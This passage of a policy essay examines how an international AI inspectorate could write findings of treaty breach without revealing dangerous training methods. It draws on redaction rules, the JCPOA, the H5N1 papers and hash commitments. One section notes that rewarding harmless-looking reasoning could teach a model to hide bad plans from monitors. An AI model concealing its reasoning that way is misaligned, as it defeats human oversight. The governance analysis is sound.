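None of these rules lets a developer remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. SB 53 and the EU code do allow deletions for commercial reasons, so a developer doesn't need to present a trade secret as a danger to the public. OpenAI generally cited intellectual property openly, which is less flattering than citing safety, but readers learn more about the company's motive.

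One fact can be sensitive for several reasons. For example, OpenAI removed figures for how much computation it had allowed individual agents. A competitor might learn from these figures how OpenAI runs its tests, and someone hoping to stage a similar attack might learn roughly how much effort it takes. The figures might also make OpenAI look careless for letting agents run for so long. The "IP" label covers only the first reason, and readers can't tell whether the others played a part.

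A reviewer with the full text can better judge whether a removal was justified. Facts about conduct, such as who received an alert and when, rarely help anyone build or attack anything, so the reviewer should be suspicious if a developer cites safety as the reason for removing them. The reviewer can also ask for a vaguer replacement. Wijk and colleagues replaced figures with phrases such as "large budget", which still showed that some agents had far more resources than others. A developer that refuses even this should have a very good explanation. The reviewer should also check whether the developer has released the same kind of detail elsewhere, as OpenAI had with the agents' messages.

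These checks help less when the sensitive fact is a test result. Suppose a developer finds that its model is alarmingly good at planning a biological attack, and deletes the score from its report, citing public safety. Publishing the score would be an existence disclosure. It wouldn't show anyone how to build such a model, but it may help attackers choose which model to steal or misuse. It would also be bad publicity for the developer. If the developer marks the deletion as "a test result withheld for public safety", most readers will guess that the result was bad.

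SB 53 allows for this problem by requiring developers to explain a deletion only as far as the reason for it permits. The exception is sensible, but a developer could also use it to avoid explaining a deletion made only to avoid embarrassment. Someone who has read the full text might be able to tell the difference, but the law's section on deletions does not require the developer to show that text to an outside reviewer.

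## How the form of an AI rule decides what a finding must reveal

Developers choose most of what goes into their safety reports, but an inspectorate would have less choice about what goes into a finding of breach, because the finding has to show that somebody did the specific thing an agreement forbids. The wording of the rule therefore determines much of what a finding will reveal.

No binding agreement to limit the development of advanced AI appears to be in force. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the U.S. and China would hold talks by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, the subjects include risk management, model testing and human oversight. Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on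 human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their meeting records this agreement, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

Proposals are easier to find. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for constraints on AI development that outsiders could verify and audit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

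### What the draft would restrict

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Epoch AI estimates that training the open model Kimi K2.5 took six times the limit for new models. Only runs above 10²² operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the training code used only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist.

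Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

These limits would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A training run small enough to need no permission could then produce a model as capable as one that once required the largest legal run.

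The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites to escape monitoring, and advances in designing and making AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

The inspectorate would be a Coalition Technical Body, overseen by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's Research Controls division would decide which restricted research to ban and which only to monitor.

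### Who would learn what

The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or generated, including inspection results. Scher and colleagues think both countries will insist on reaching their own conclusions about compliance. In 2002 the permanent members of the Security Council received full copies of Iraq's declaration on the argument that they already had nuclear weapons. But the United States and China might not already have a forbidden AI method, and they are better placed than anyone to use it. If an American laboratory illegally discovered a much cheaper way to train models, inspectors would have to give China their account of it.

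Another article bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This protects the models, but a description of how a developer trained one would still seem to fall under the duty to share everything. Other members of the agreement would have no right to receive everything, but the Council could choose some of them to join its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed.

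The draft's first fourteen articles contain little about publication and don't require anyone to publish a reasoned finding of breach. The technical body would report to the Council on research while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The Council could also have the body hold closed technical sessions on a dispute. Its head could publish details if he thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

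Scher and colleagues acknowledge an "inherent tension" between that power and the draft's confidentiality rules. They reply that the IAEA also has a confidentiality rule and still publishes detailed reports. It does, but it edited its reports on Iran unevenly, so a new inspectorate can't learn from its example which details to leave out.

Those articles require a government to publish a statement only when it uses force or sabotage. A state that attacked or seized another's AI hardware would have to identify publicly the activities and assets it was targeting, at the start or as soon as security allowed. The attacker would write this statement, not the inspectorate. This matters because the Council's decisions generally need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a formal finding against itself. The public might then get only two rival national accounts, both drawn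 from the same unfiltered files.

The draft defines restricted research in outline and leaves the Research Controls division to set the boundary and answer researchers' questions. If the division tells a researcher that his half-finished idea is prohibited, he learns that people with access to inspection data take it seriously. The division would reveal less by ruling on broad areas of research than on single ideas. The head of the technical body could also move the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Attentive readers would guess from a sudden change that somebody had found something, and roughly in which area.

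### A quantity, a capability or a method

Under a limit on computing, a finding could be as short as "The developer used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train the model, four times the permitted amount." The evidence would be figures for chips, hours and electricity, none of which reveals how the model works. The operation count still carries some risk, because a reader who also knows how well the model performs learns roughly how much computing such performance takes. An inspectorate can avoid most of this risk by leaving out the model's performance, since the breach doesn't depend on it.

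Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

A finding that a capability limit was breached has to describe what the model can do: "In the agreed tests, the model broke into well-defended networks without human help, which the agreement forbids." Such a finding is an existence disclosure, like OpenAI's announcement of o1.

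A finding may be able to report a capability as a number instead. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower scores are better). A finding could then read, "The model's perplexity on the agreed text was below the permitted minimum."

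That sentence doesn't reveal any particular harmful ability. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls the company's own perplexity results competitively sensitive, so even bare scores may help rivals. The public might also wonder why a score for predicting text should lead to sanctions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a model's score is below a threshold doesn't prove that the threshold is the right one.

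OpenAI's proposal also suggests a safer kind of finding. Before crossing the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models reliably. An inspectorate could report that a developer had crossed it without showing this, much as the IAEA's Board can act when it cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. Readers would learn that a model had passed the threshold, but not what it had done in tests.

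A ban on a method is the hardest kind of rule to enforce discreetly, because the accused must know which method is at issue to answer the charge, and other developers must know it to avoid using it. A finding might read, "The developer trained the model by the method described in item 4 of the annex." If the annex is public, the sensitive description is already in the treaty, as it was when governments listed the Novichok chemicals. The finding then adds only that somebody thought the method worth the risk, which mildly confirms its value. If the annex is secret, the public can't tell what the developer did wrong.

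The draft's whitelist could let an inspectorate publish a finding without revealing the technique involved. It could write, "The developer used a training technique that is not on the approved list," and the developer would know which technique was meant. Scher and colleagues regard the use of a new technique as evidence of illegal research, so the statement would be some evidence of a breach. However, the list applies only to runs above 10²² operations, and a developer could experiment below that level. It could also claim that its technique was a small variation on an approved one. To rebut this, the inspectorate would have to explain the difference, though perhaps only to the Council or a cleared reviewer.

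Some plans would give an inspectorate less to hide. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by forecasters and researchers, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. A finding could then discuss most training methods freely. Control would have to come from measures other than secrecy, including what *Plan A* calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

### Banned methods that are safe to describe

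An agreement might forbid a training method because it makes AI systems harder to oversee, not because it makes them more powerful. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its written reasoning looks harmless. The model might learn to keep a bad plan but hide it from anyone monitoring that reasoning. If governments banned such training, an inspectorate could probably describe a breach in full, because few developers would gain anything by copying it. Publication might even help by warning developers who were doing something similar without realising the danger.

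The draft also restricts training methods designed to evade the limits on computing. These methods make a developer harder to inspect, and a clear description of them would help another developer that wanted to cheat.

Other methods could be mixed cases. A model that reasons in a form people can't read might be harder to oversee but also cheaper to run, which would give rivals a reason to copy it. When governments ban a method, they could record why, so that an editor writing a finding ten years later would know whether the method's description needed protection.

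### Section T of the Iran nuclear deal

Governments can also define a forbidden activity by its purpose, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Section T, in the text circulated by the UN Security Council (2016), bars Iran from four kinds of work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive: simulating such a device on a computer, and developing or using certain detonation systems, instruments for recording explosions, and neutron sources. The section is only a few lines long and contains no dimensions or performance figures. It disclosed very little, because the IAEA's 2011 annex had already covered all four subjects.

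The deal forbids the detonation systems and recording instruments only if they are "suitable" for a nuclear device or its development. Even then, Iran could use them for other purposes if the deal's Joint Commission approved and the work was monitored. The exception was necessary because oil exploration laboratories also use detonation systems of this type, as Blanc (2017) points out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*.

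Section T contains no test of suitability. Amano, still head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that "more clarification would be helpful", and the agency's technical managers reportedly wanted the parties to agree on detailed specifications for equipment that would cause concern. Blanc opposed this and preferred to investigate case by case. He thought a list could stop inspectors from following up suspicions based on context, and might "essentially license" Iran to work just below the listed values. The agency could already consult the specifications of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls.

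His argument is persuasive about opening an investigation but less so about finishing one. To find Iran in breach, the Board would have needed to hear why a particular system was suitable for a bomb, and Iran would have been entitled to dispute that explanation. The negotiators kept the technical detail out of the rule and so left it for a future finding. The approval procedure would have helped a little, since a missing approval is easy to prove and safe to publish, but Iran could still have argued that its equipment was unsuitable for a bomb and therefore needed no approval.

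The draft AI agreement also defines restricted training research by its effect. The definition covers improvements that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs. This has the advantage of including methods nobody has invented yet, without describing any of them.

But this wording would cause more trouble in a finding than Section T's. The IAEA could have argued that a detonation system was suitable for a bomb without showing that Iran had one that worked. To prove that a training method significantly increases capability, an inspectorate has to show that the method works and roughly how well, which is exactly what an imitator would want to know. Requiring advance approval for all new methods avoids this problem but holds up a lot of harmless work.

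### Verification that gives only a yes or no

Inspectors might be able to check a rule without learning the sensitive detail. The idea comes from nuclear disarmament. If a state promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, but the measurements that would prove it could also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier takes the measurements inside a closed system, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The state being inspected worries that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it shows green whatever is in the container.

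In a 2014 Nature paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from computer science, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Inspectors need a reference warhead that they accept as genuine. They pass neutrons through it, and through the object they want to check, onto sets of detectors. Before the test, the state secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would add T counts to a detector, the state loads that detector with N − T, where N is the same for every detector. A genuine warhead therefore brings each total to (N − T) + T = N. Inspectors see the same total everywhere, apart from random scatter, and learn nothing about T. If the state also randomises the starting counts properly, the scatter reveals nothing either.

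A state could cheat by loading the detectors with counts that make a fake warhead look right. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use with which object. Counts that suit the fake would give the wrong total for the reference warhead, so the state has at best an even chance of passing each round and is very unlikely to pass several.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes comparable methods for AI. A secure processor attached to a chip could check that the chip is doing the work its owner declared. Inspectors could also re-run part of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. The two sides could test a capability in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code they have both approved, so that neither sees the other's secrets. A mutually trusted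 AI system might one day examine more complicated properties and report only its verdict. Most of these methods need years of research, and current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

A whitelist would suit this kind of checking because the system would need to contain only the approved techniques, much as the warhead test needs only a genuine warhead. A system that searched for forbidden methods would have to contain descriptions of them, which would make it worth stealing.

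However, these methods mainly check computing that somebody has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. Of the six approaches to verification they describe, the ones that could be ready soonest rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower who reports a forbidden method will probably explain how it works. So for the next few years, inspectors would often learn the sensitive details even if they didn't want to.

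An inspectorate that never learns a detail cannot leak it, and would have nothing to hand over to the United States and China under the draft agreement. But it also cannot explain a disputed result. A red light might mean a breach, a faulty device or an honest mistake in the declaration. Running the same model twice can also give slightly different outputs, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems to solve. The accused government would blame the equipment, and the inspectorate could only repeat that the light had been red. By contrast, the IAEA could answer Iran's explanations for its detonators one by one because it knew what Iran was alleged to have done.

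A failed test can also reveal more than a passed one. In the 2014 scheme, if an object adds S counts where a genuine warhead would add T, the total is N − T + S, so inspectors can work out the difference between S and T. This would expose some of a state's secrets even if it had brought the wrong container by accident.

Before any dispute arose, governments could test the equipment on made-up legal and illegal cases, so that both sides had seen it distinguish between them. They could repeat a disputed test on a second device from a different manufacturer. Developers could also keep a sealed record of what went into each test, which a cleared reviewer would open only after repeated failures. That would give up some secrecy, but only in disputed cases. If a state refused to unseal the record, the inspectorate could report that. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal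 itself a violation.

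## How to write a finding about a prohibited AI training method

Suppose an agreement bans a class of training methods because they make powerful AI much cheaper to build. Its public annex defines the class broadly, much as governments listed whole families of Novichoks. Researchers have already published 20 methods that fall within it. Developers must avoid them all, but one of them, M, works at large scale, and the public doesn't know which one it is. A country named Arland secretly trains a model with M, an employee of its national laboratory tells the inspectorate, and inspectors find records of the run at a data centre. Arland and every figure about the case are fictional.

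Because this ban covers a class of methods, the inspectors can prove a breach by showing that Arland used one of them, without telling the public which one.

### An unsafe first draft

An inspector who thought only about convincing readers might write the text below. Square brackets stand for details that a real draft would spell out.

1. Arland's national laboratory trained a large model with [name of M], which article 6 of the agreement forbids.
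2. The run used [number] chips for [number] days.
3. The finished model scored [score] on [test], far above the laboratory's earlier models.
4. The laboratory bought a special dataset for the run from [company].
5. It declared the run as weather forecasting and hid the real work by [means].
6. [Employee] reported the run, and inspectors found [file] on [server].
7. Engineers [first step], then [second step] with [setting] at [value], and cured early failures by [fix].
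8. M is the method proposed in [paper], and the laboratory's tests show that [two other published methods] do not work.

The opening sentence states the breach, so it has to stay in some form, but it also reveals the method. Describing what the method does could reveal the whole idea, so the inspector can instead write, in the treaty's own words, that the laboratory used "a method in the class restricted by article 6". Arland will know which method is meant.

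The number of chips and days shows that this was a major training run and not a small experiment. But an imitator can learn from an exact figure how much computing M takes. A range is enough to show the scale of the run, provided that the inspectorate fixed its bands before the case. If it makes up a range for the case, readers will guess that the true figure is near the middle.

The test score is an existence disclosure. It isn't needed, because article 6 bans the method however well the model performs. Without the score, readers will still suspect that some method in the class works, since a state is unlikely to risk sanctions for one that fails, but they won't learn how well it works.

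The supplier's name adds little to the proof of the breach, and an imitator could use it to find the same supplier. Export-control officials need the name to watch for similar orders, so it belongs in a version for governments.

The sentence on concealment mixes a useful fact with a harmful one. Arland's false declaration is good evidence and reveals no technique, but an account of how the run was hidden would help others cheat. The inspector should leave out the method, keep the declaration, and add the results of checks on it. If those checks show that the weather service received no forecasts from the site and that no weather data arrived there, the finding can say so, and the public can follow the argument without knowing anything about AI.

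Naming the employee isn't one of the six disclosures, but it could get him arrested. Giving the file's name might expose him too if few people could open the file. If the records at the data centre prove the case without his report, the finding can rely on them.

That leaves the engineers' steps, which are recipe-level detail but also the direct proof that the laboratory used a restricted method. A range or a vaguer phrase would not prove this. The fix for early failures is especially sensitive because it puts tacit knowledge into writing. Only a statement from cleared reviewers can replace the sentence that describes these steps.

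Secret evidence can lead to error and abuse, because fewer people look for mistakes in it and an inspectorate under political pressure might pick reviewers who will agree with it. The agreement should therefore name a pool of reviewers before any case arises, and the reviewers for each case should come from states outside the dispute. Reviewers should be free to question the inspectors and publish a dissent.

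The inspectorate could also test the reviewers, as the OPCW tested its laboratories with control samples. It would mix Arland's records with records of lawful training runs, remove the labels and ask the reviewers which run broke the rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that where a verification tool can also enforce a rule, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Several parties should also have to approve sanctions that depend on partly secret evidence.

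Some risk would remain, because the reviewers might all share a mistaken belief about the traces that M leaves, and no outsider could correct them.

### The price of naming the right method

The last sentence of the draft identifies the paper that proposed M. This adds nothing to the proof and only provides confirmation. An invented example shows how valuable that confirmation could be.

A rival laboratory knows that exactly one of the 20 published methods works and thinks each equally likely. A proper trial of one method costs $5 million. If the rival tests them in turn, the right one is as likely to come first as twentieth, so the expected number of trials is

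(1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5.

That costs $52.5 million on average. If the finding names M, the rival needs only one $5 million trial and saves $47.5 million on average.

Partial hints also save the rival money. With *n* methods left to test, the expected cost is $2.5 million × (*n* + 1), so each failed method that the finding rules out saves $2.5 million. A remark that narrows the field from 20 to 5 saves $37.5 million, which is most of what the rival would save if the finding named the method. An inspector might write such a remark without noticing, for example by mentioning that the laboratory needed a special dataset when only five of the methods require one. This is another reason to keep the supplier out of the public text.

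The saving depends heavily on the assumptions. A rival that already gave M a 50% chance, and divided the rest equally, would expect to need 6 trials and would save $25 million. If instead AI agents cut the cost of a trial to $50,000, the name would save only $475,000, and hiding it would hardly be worth the loss of credibility. The calculation also assumes that the rival knows one of the methods works. A laboratory that doubted this might never have started, and news of Arland's breach could help it more than the name would.

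### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The edited finding will protect M only if readers cannot work out what the inspector removed. There must also be a secure way to show the full evidence to those entitled to see it. American officials faced both problems when they tried to remove the methods from two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

Research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government on research open to misuse, read the groups' papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it was working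 on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need. The board's statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, Fouchier had already reported his result at a conference in Malta in September, so the deletions could at best protect the methods and the specific genetic changes.

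In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to read the full and redacted texts under tight security. The group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted their work published. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Surveillance laboratories in many countries needed the missing data urgently, and nobody had a workable way to share it with them and keep it confidential. According to the meeting's report, knowledgeable scientists could also easily work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. Nobody tested that prediction, since the journals never published the redacted versions.

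WKYU (2012), a public radio station, reported that American officials had begun setting up a secure system but ran into legal problems with sharing the material worldwide. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, says more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job.

At the end of March the board reversed its advice. It had read revised manuscripts, questioned the researchers, and received a security briefing and new information on the virus in nature. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods and results after further revision. All 18 voters had access to the same manuscript, but the majority wrote that the data were "not immediately enabling", while the minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling".

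If the government had asked only one expert whether the paper was dangerous, the public would have received a confident answer and never learned how divided the experts were. The inspectorate in Arland's case should therefore appoint several cleared reviewers and publish their votes and reasons, as the NSABB did.

The access problem should be easier to solve for a finding about M. The flu data had honest users all over the world, whereas only some governments and a few reviewers need to see how Arland trained its model. But the NSABB and the WHO group both wanted a system for sharing sensitive research, and none existed. So the reading room, its rules and its operating budget have to be in place before the first breach.

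Reconstruction is probably a bigger risk for M, because AI agents can test guesses with little effort. Before publishing, the inspectorate should ask teams who have not seen the evidence to pick M from the 20 candidates using the best available agents, first without the draft and then with it. Random guessing would succeed once in 20 attempts on average. If the teams do much better with the draft, the text is helping them identify M.

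### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

The Smyth Report, the official American history named after the physicist Henry Smyth, gave Soviet bomb designers more confidence in 1945. The US Army issued about 1,000 copies within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to withhold technical details but was willing to say broadly which ways of making bomb material had worked. He thought people could learn this too easily from newspapers for it to stay secret. Critics replied that knowing which methods had worked was the main help, because anyone who chose one of them would find the details. The critics would very likely be right about a training method like M.

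Princeton University Press published a new edition that September without a sentence about an unexpected problem in the reactors that made plutonium. Groves's staff had considered the sentence a borderline secret, and someone evidently decided to remove it after all. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. Its stated source was the Princeton edition, and it showed signs of following that edition, yet it contained the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that a Soviet specialist had studied the report closely and that the secret was lost.

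The deletion failed, and the translation shows that the translators used more than one edition. It is less clear that the deletion alerted them to the sentence, though people tell this story as proof that deleting something draws attention to it. A collector who compared his own copies later reported that the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence. A Soviet reader could have noticed it in another edition because of what it said, regardless of Princeton's deletion.

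Either way, the inspectorate has one chance to remove sensitive details, before it publishes. If it publishes the name of M's supplier in March and removes it in April, readers can compare the two versions and see what it removed. They can do the same if a fuller version for governments leaks. The inspectorate can make that comparison less revealing by writing the public text from scratch, so that the two versions also differ in many harmless ways.

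### Arland's reply and the danger of leaks

Critics of secret evidence also object that the accused cannot answer it. Arland can safely see its own records, but the inspectors' explanation of why those records indicate M is riskier to share. Arland already knows what M is if it is guilty, but if it is innocent and the inspectors have misread its records, the explanation could teach it a banned method.

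The inspectorate could therefore start by asking Arland to explain the site, dates and records in dispute. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, a few experts chosen by Arland could read the technical explanation in a secure room, without taking copies. They should be able to question the inspectors and put Arland's case to the reviewers. This could still reveal M to people who didn't know it, but convicting a state on an explanation its experts have never seen would be worse.

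Arland should also have a right to publish its reply with the finding, subject to the same editing. Nobody can stop Arland from describing M in a speech or quoting the confidential evidence selectively, as Lavrov did with the OPCW's report. The reviewers should be ready to say in public whether such a quotation is fair.

A third objection, that full versions leak, is correct, and dozens of governments can't be expected to keep a document secret. The version for governments should therefore contain nothing that would do great harm if a newspaper published it. It can include the supplier and exact computing figures, but not M's name, because knowing it would save every recipient the same $47.5 million. The recipe should stay in one file that people read only where it is kept.

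A sealed file would conflict with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires inspectors to hand everything to the United States and China. Negotiators who wanted such a file would have to exempt details that would let a reader reproduce the method, and the two countries might refuse.

### Sealing the file with a hash

If the evidence stays sealed for years, readers will want to know that nobody has changed it. A cryptographic hash function can help. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find a second file that gives the same string.

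The inspectorate can make a cryptographic commitment to the file by publishing its hash on the day of the finding and keeping the file secret. Anyone who receives the file later can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the file is the one the inspectorate had on the day of the finding.

Hashing fails to hide the text if the text is easy to guess. Suppose the inspectorate hashes the sentence "The method was number 7 on the list." A rival can hash all 20 possible sentences and see which result matches. This takes a fraction of a second and saves the rival $47.5 million.

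The remedy is to add a long random value *r* to the text *m* before hashing, and to publish

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that *r* and *m* are joined end to end. The inspectorate keeps *r* secret with the file. If *r* has 256 random bits, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each of the 20 sentences, which is impossible. On the day of release the inspectorate publishes *r* and *m* together, and anyone can check them against *c*.

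The inspectorate should do this separately for every document, with a new random value each time. It could then open the electricity records during a dispute and keep the recipe sealed.

Anthropic has used hashes in this way for undisclosed software flaws. In April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used programs. The company described some that developers had already fixed, published hashes of the details of many others, and promised to reveal those details once a fix was in place. By 2 November, its public ledger contained 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026).

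According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a fixed-format document with the flaw's location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and the project's name when the period for confidential repairs ends. Readers can then normally download the original document and check it.

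The published list of fields doesn't include a random value. The omission is probably safe here, because an attacker would have to guess a long description word for word, along with an identifier and exact times. An inspectorate couldn't count on the same protection for a one-line document.

The ledger also shows that a hash can't prove a claim is true. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, so a few were not real, and Anthropic warns that the 3,225 flaws it reported without such a review may include false alarms. A forged training log would also produce a valid hash.

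Hashes also do not show that a record is complete. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looked at the ledger about three weeks after its launch. His *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that the ledger left out the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named in its first announcement. Anthropic's page listed that flaw by November, but a reader who checked every hash in the early ledger would not have learned that anything was missing. If inspectors omitted from the sealed file a document that helped Arland, the file's hash would not reveal the omission, but Arland could if it had a copy of the document.

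Anthropic takes the date beside a hash from its own records and says that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. The inspectorate should send its hashes to every government and several newspapers on the day of the finding, so that nobody has to rely on the inspectorate's own records for the date.

A dishonest inspectorate could also hash two contradictory files and later open whichever suited it. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks the entry if it withdraws a finding, so readers can at least count the commitments it never opened. The inspectorate should likewise publish the number of sealed documents and account for each one.

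### When to open the file

With software, the natural time to publish is after users have installed the fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) contains the company's rules. In the passages Garrity quotes, Anthropic promises details after 90 days or when a fix appears, whichever comes first, but also says it will generally wait 45 days after a fix. There are further exceptions. Garrity found ten flaws that Anthropic had not revealed after more than 90 days, and complained that the real deadline was hard to determine.

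Nobody can issue a fix for M. Its description may become less valuable over time, because other researchers may discover the method or find a better one. But M also comes within reach of more people. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that took Arland 5,000 chips would take about 560 two years later. An automatic release date could therefore fall when the description is still valuable and more people can use it.

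It would be better to require a decision at fixed intervals. Every two years, for example, the inspectorate would have to release each sealed document or publicly give a new reason for keeping it sealed. Otherwise officials will tend to leave it sealed, since they can be blamed for a leak but are rarely blamed for a delay. If someone else shows publicly that M works, the inspectorate should review the file at once. Documents with no technical content, such as the inspectorate's letters to Arland, need no delay.

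CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the WHO group wanted the bird flu papers published in full, but only after a plan to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. An inspectorate could likewise delay publishing Arland's method of concealment until inspectors elsewhere have learned to detect it.

### Who should decide on deletions

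In the bird flu case, nobody was clearly in charge. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the NSABB had no legal authority over publication. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said he should not be the "supreme court" for such decisions. When the US National Institutes of Health endorsed full publication in April 2012, the Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012).

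The inspectors who wrote the finding on Arland should not decide alone which details to publish. They know the evidence best, but they want readers to believe them and may keep a vivid detail that should be removed. Arland would be a worse choice because it could claim that any embarrassing detail is dangerous. A council of governments would bring in the rivalries that the inspectorate is supposed to stay out of.

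A small standing panel seems the least bad option. Some of its members should have trained large models, because someone who hasn't may not notice that a harmless-looking phrase rules out 15 of the 20 candidates. At least one member should be assigned to argue for publication. The panel should be separate from the inspection team so that its review is more independent. Epstein explains that American policy since 2013 has sent proposals for the riskiest flu research to officials above the agency that would fund it for much the same reason.

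Arland and other governments could ask for deletions, but only the panel could make them. If the panel is evenly split on a passage, it should withhold the passage for a short fixed period and then vote again, because nobody can take back a published method. It should not be able to remove the verdict, the dates, a refusal to cooperate or a reviewer's dissent. The panel should state in a note how many items it withheld and why, using categories like those the IAEA gave for its cuts to Iraq's declaration.

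The panel should be small, because it would add to the number of people who know M, and it should start early. The NSABB observed that people should identify dangerous research near its beginning, not when a manuscript is ready to print. Inspectors could mark each document as they collect it. Such marking would have spared the Swiss government from destroying the Tinners' ordinary business papers along with the bomb plans.

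### The finished versions

After the panel has done its work, the contents of the first draft end up in different places.

| Content | Public version | Version for the parties | Sealed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The class in article 6 | The class in article 6 | M and the steps used |
| Computing | A broad range | Exact figures | Full logs |
| Model's test scores | Omitted | Omitted | Included |
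| Supplier | Omitted | Named | Invoices |
| Concealment | The false declaration | The means, once inspectors can detect it | Full account |
| Employee | Omitted | Omitted | Identity under a separate seal |
| Other published methods | Omitted | Omitted | The laboratory's results |

The public version might read:

> Arland has breached article 6 of the agreement. Between March and June, its national laboratory trained a large model by a method in the class that the article restricts. The run used between 1,000 and 10,000 advanced chips and lasted more than a month. Arland had declared this work as weather forecasting, but in those months the site received no weather data and sent no forecasts to Arland's weather service. Experts chosen by Arland saw the technical evidence, and we attach their reply. Five reviewers from states outside the dispute read the full evidence and also picked out this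 run from unlabelled records that included lawful runs. All five concluded that the laboratory had used a restricted method. One reviewer doubted that the laboratory's director knew this, and we attach that reviewer's reasons. We have withheld 46 documents: 31 describe the method or its results, nine concern suppliers or concealment, and six could identify individuals. We list a hash for each and will review them all within two years.

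Someone who distrusts the inspectorate can check the facts about the weather service, at least in principle, but has only the reviewers' word for the central claim that the method was restricted.

So that governments can act, the version for the parties adds the supplier's name, the exact computing figures, and the inspectorate's reasons for regarding this breach as more serious than earlier ones. A government that wants to know more can question the reviewers in a closed session, but the reviewers may not name M.

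The sealed file contains the logs, the code, the inspectors' technical explanation and the random values for the hashes. It should also contain anything the inspectors found that favours Arland. The inspectorate keeps one copy. A state outside the dispute, preferably one without the computing to use M, keeps another under seal, because the published hashes would be useless if no copy survived.
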